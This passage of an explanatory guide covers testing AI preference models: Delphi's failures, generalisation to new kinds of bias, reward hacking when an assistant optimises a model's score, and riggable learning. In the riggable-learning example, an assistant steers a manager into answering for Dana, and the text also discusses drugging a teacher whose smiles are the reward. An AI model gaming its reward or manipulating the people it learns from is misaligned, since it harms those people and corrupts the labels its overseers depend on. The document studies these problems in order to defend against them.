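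A related test changes one quantity step by step. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports Delphi's verdicts on spending different sums on Christmas presents for one's children. Fifteen dollars was "reasonable", $15,000 and $15 million were both "okay", and only $15 billion was "wasteful". For Dana, the project could raise the pay on offer in steps and see whether the model ever stops treating her refusal as a preference. If it does, the project could check whether people who know her find that sum believable.

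### Cases unlike the training examples

A model can follow the facts in familiar cases and still fail on a kind of mistake that nobody labelled. How much this matters depends on which of the two scenarios described in *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) is true.

In the optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are enough, such as one case of anchoring marked as a bias and the statement that people are at least weakly rational. From these the program forms its own categories of preference, belief and bias, which turn out to be close to ours. Although the labels contain little information, they let the program use the vast amount in psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels, because it can now roughly recognise a preference and tell a sincere statement from a lie or a metaphor.

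In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. In a variant of the earlier chocolate examples from *Anchoring vs Taste*, a buyer's offer rises from £1 to £3 either when a wheel stops at a high number (anchoring) or when the buyer discovers that the chocolate contains nuts (taste). Racial prejudice and hindsight bias, by contrast, have little in common with anchoring or with each other.

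A program in this position sorts the labelled cases correctly but makes large errors as soon as it is given other cases. Correcting those errors extends its accuracy only a little. Armstrong argues that more intelligence doesn't help, because even an ideal reasoner will misclassify pictures if its examples are too few or wrongly labelled. More reading doesn't help either, because a program without our knowledge of people learns only that somebody wrote a given sentence. When we read an old saying that civil strife is worse than war, we ask who said it and what he had lived through, and we use that knowledge to judge how literally to take it.

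A project can find out which scenario describes its model by holding out whole families of cases instead of single texts. It might train on labelled examples of anchoring and of sticking with what one has, then test on hindsight, prejudice and the illusion of control, with equal numbers of mistakes and real preferences. Accuracy of 85 per cent on the familiar families and 80 per cent on the new ones would favour the optimistic scenario. A fall to about 50 per cent in each new family until that family has its own labels would favour the pessimistic one. The test cases should be freshly written and avoid the textbook names, since a language model's training text probably already describes hindsight bias as a bias. They should also include matched pairs like the wheel and the nuts.

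The evidence so far is indirect. Delphi reached 86.9 per cent accuracy after training on 0.1 per cent of its examples, or about 1,400. This suggests a model trained on a few labels can draw on much that it has already learned. But the test cases came from the same collections as the training cases, and the labels recorded approval, so Delphi never had to distinguish what someone wanted from a mistake.

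*Humans interpreting humans* gives another reason for hope: people's models of one another are remarkably alike. Almost everyone agrees that a man who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry, and that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. A program trained on human writing is constantly exposed to these assumptions.

Training on human reasons improved a model's rationale consistency on the original test but hardly changed it in creative writing. Some preferences also reverse between datasets, which is a bad sign, though this may be because voters on different websites want different things.

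We would expect good results close to the labelled examples in both scenarios. So if a language model's training texts were full of people like Dana, we can't use its sensible answers about her to work out which scenario we are in, however fluent they are.

### What happened to Delphi

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, shows that a model can score high on held-out labels and still be far from ready for use. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, as 1.7 million moral judgements of everyday situations, but the number of separate human judgements is much smaller. The largest source has about 292,000 short rules of thumb, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", which the researchers expanded into some 1.45 million entries by negating them, turning them into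 questions and adding context. Scruples supplied only about 28,000 comparisons.

On unseen examples, Delphi's answers agreed with crowdworkers' judgements 92.8 per cent of the time. The figure was 60.2 per cent for GPT-3 without examples to imitate, and 79.5 per cent for GPT-4, which the researchers added for the 2025 article. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked Delphi's answers, and the original judgements came from the same platform, so any prejudice common among its workers would have raised the score.

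The public then asked questions that crowdworkers had not. Visitors soon got Delphi to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, according to Carnegie Council. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and shortly afterwards users had to tick three boxes before asking anything. Other failures were merely odd. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Some failures reflected missing cultural knowledge, as when Delphi called eating with the left hand in India "normal".

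By the time of the revised preprint, the website had received more than four million queries. Jiang and colleagues asked at least three annotators to check each answer to 78,131 of these queries and correct it if necessary. Retraining the model on the checked answers cut the disagreements about human rights from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. In a separate experiment, they combined Delphi with written moral rules such as "do not kill". Accuracy rose by 3.7 per cent on deliberately difficult questions from the website but fell by 2.0 per cent on the Norm Bank, so a developer who looked only at held-out labels would have rejected that version.

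In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue that a model like Delphi is "unsafe at any accuracy", so repairing it would not solve the problem. Part of their case is that its labels mix different kinds of judgement. Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad", which is health advice. Its output is "you shouldn't" for both a pregnant woman and a Mormon drinking coffee, although the first case concerns health and the second religion. The answer to "Should I do my homework?" also depends on whether the speaker means her desires, her goals or the rules. These examples are another reason to label wants, mistakes and approval separately.

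Talat and colleagues mainly object that a moral verdict tells people what they ought to do. Delphi's makers said it only described what people think, but the reply "It's wrong" is a moral judgement. An average of opinions is also a poor guide to ethics. Averaging a crowd's guesses of an ox's weight worked because the ox had a weight, but Talat and colleagues say morality has no such answer to check against, and societies improve their views through argument and dissent. A model trained on judgements from a place where most people are hostile to Roma could learn that hostility as a norm. People also can't argue with the model or hold it responsible.

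Delphi's makers accept some of this. In the revised preprint, they say they are not prescribing how anyone should act, and in the 2025 article they describe Delphi more narrowly, as a predictor of US participants' moral judgements. They call it an experiment that is not ready to guide people's decisions. To address prejudice, they follow the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's judgements and later added that principles of justice must be able to overrule those judgements. They also cite research that finds important similarities between people's moral systems, which gives them some hope of finding moral views that nearly everyone shares.

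This answers the complaint about whose views the model contains better than the complaint that it gives verdicts. An answer such as "most American crowdworkers would call this rude" would have matched the stated aim. The objection about averages is weaker for a preference learner, because what Dana wants is more like the weight of the ox, in that guesses about it can be right or wrong even if no scale can measure it. But averaging worked for the ox because the guessers didn't all err in the same direction.

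Delphi, with 11 billion parameters, is outdated technology. GPT-4, the strongest model it was compared with, dates from 2023, so Delphi's 13-point lead doesn't show how it would compare with current systems. GPT-5.4's success in predicting people's choices between life stories is more recent, but those people were choosing what they wanted for themselves, not making moral judgements. A fair test of a current model would use everyday dilemmas written after its training ended, with judges from several countries.

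### When an assistant optimises the score

So far the model has judged only cases that people gave it. If developers train an assistant to earn high scores from the model, training will favour whatever answers score highest, including those the model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, introduces the problem with King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched would turn to gold came true even for his food and his daughter.

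Random error alone can make the highest-scoring answers look better than they are. Suppose the true value of possible answers varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's score adds an unrelated error with the same standard deviation. The errors average zero over all the answers, but they are positive on average among those with the highest scores.

| Answers to choose from | Model's score for the winner | Winner's true value |
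|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

These are averages that assume normally distributed errors. Picking from more answers still gives a better winner on average, but half of the winner's score is error however many answers are compared, so the score overstates the winner's quality by more as the number of answers grows.

A rare, large error does more damage. Suppose the model scores 999 of 1,000 pieces of advice correctly but gives its top score to "take the better-paid job", whatever the person has said. An assistant that always gives the highest-scoring advice will then tell everyone to take the better-paid job, which is wrong for Dana and anyone else who would rather keep their evenings free.

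An audit can suggest which errors to test for. Movva and colleagues found that annotators in one dataset marked down answers that expressed uncertainty, probably because they wanted help, so an assistant could raise its score by never admitting doubt. To find errors that nobody predicted, the project can sort the assistant's answers by score and ask people who know the subjects to judge samples from the middle and the top without seeing the scores. If the top answers are no better than the middle ones, the model's score is no longer a useful target. The project needs to repeat the test after each round of training because the assistant's answers will have changed.

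### When an assistant can influence its labels

An assistant that is still learning what Dana wants can also raise its score by changing what it learns. The post *Learning and manipulating learning* summarises *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), a paper by Armstrong and co-authors on this problem. It describes an AI that must find out whether humans prefer cake or death by questioning two guards, one of whom always lies.

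A process can be safe from manipulation without being accurate. An AI can manipulate even the seemingly careful process of working out which guard is honest, asking him, and taking his answer as the truth. If the AI expects him to say "cake", and death is easier to provide, it does better by never asking, or by forcing him to say "death". Asking a guard at random and obeying his answer avoids this problem, but the answer will be wrong half the time.

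The paper calls a learning process unriggable if nothing the AI does can change what it expects to conclude on average. Suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that Dana wants her evenings or the promotion. If it asks her and she answers honestly, it will end up certain one way or the other, and its average belief in "evenings" will be

½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

which is where it started. If it can arrange for her manager to answer instead, and knows he will say "promotion", the average falls to 0 before anybody has spoken.

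There is an incentive to do this when one wish is easier to serve than another. In this invented case, the assistant is worth 10 to Dana if she wants the promotion and gets help with it, and 6 if she wants her evenings free and gets help with that. Arranging for the manager to answer takes some of her time, which reduces that value by 1.

| What the assistant does | Value if she wants the promotion | Value if she wants her evenings | Score the assistant expects |
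|---|---|---|---|
| Asks Dana and does what she says | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Gets the manager to answer, then pursues the promotion | 9 | −1 | 9 |

Using the manager is worse for Dana whatever she wants. The assistant still chooses it, because it will judge the result by the wish it has arranged to learn. The paper proves that this can happen with any riggable process. There is always some way of matching reward functions to the process's conclusions that makes it optimal to take an action certain to lose value under every one of those functions.

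A stronger condition than unriggability is that learning should be uninfluenceable, meaning that its conclusion depends only on facts about the world outside the AI's control. An unriggable process is also uninfluenceable if the AI considers a wide enough range of possible worlds. One remedy is to have the AI learn what Dana would have said if it had asked her at the start, so that later pressure on her can't change the answer.

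A reader of the post pointed out that the condition permits some obvious abuses. Suppose an AI's reward is permanently fixed as the amount its teacher smiles. The AI can't influence what it learns, because it has nothing left to learn, but it has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. This objection seems right, because the condition protects the labels but doesn't protect the teacher if the labels reward the wrong thing.

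An assistant can't influence a preference model trained once on old texts, because it can't change what people have already written. It can influence a model that is retrained on comments from people who have been using the assistant. To check for this, a project can ask a random half of new users to write down what they want before they first talk to the assistant, and the other half afterwards. If 50 per cent of 200 people want the promotion beforehand and 65 per cent of another 200 want it afterwards, the 15-point gap is larger than its margin of error of about 10 points. The assistant may have taught people something useful, or it may merely have persuaded them. Until the project knows which, it should retrain only on what people wrote beforehand.

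### Results that should block use

The team should set limits for acceptable results before it runs any tests, because people who have spent a year on a model will find reasons to excuse its failures. Some failures rule out only one kind of use.

| Result | What it should block |
|---|---|
| The model repeats a known prejudice of the authors on the trusted cases | Any use that affects the people concerned |
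| A detail that the project has ruled irrelevant, such as the subject's sex, changes the ranking | Any use, until retraining removes the effect on newly written cases |
| A change of tone reverses verdicts more often than two careful human coders disagree | Use without a person reading the text |
| Accuracy is close to guessing on a new family of cases | Use on that family |
| Top-scoring answers are no better than middling ones | Training an assistant on the scores |
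| Talking to the assistant changes people's labels | Retraining on labels written afterwards |

The more a model will be used, the more tests it needs. If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent. That may be acceptable for a tool that sorts 500 texts for a researcher to read. Delphi's failure rate on human rights was 1.3 per cent, which over four million queries would mean 52,000 bad answers.
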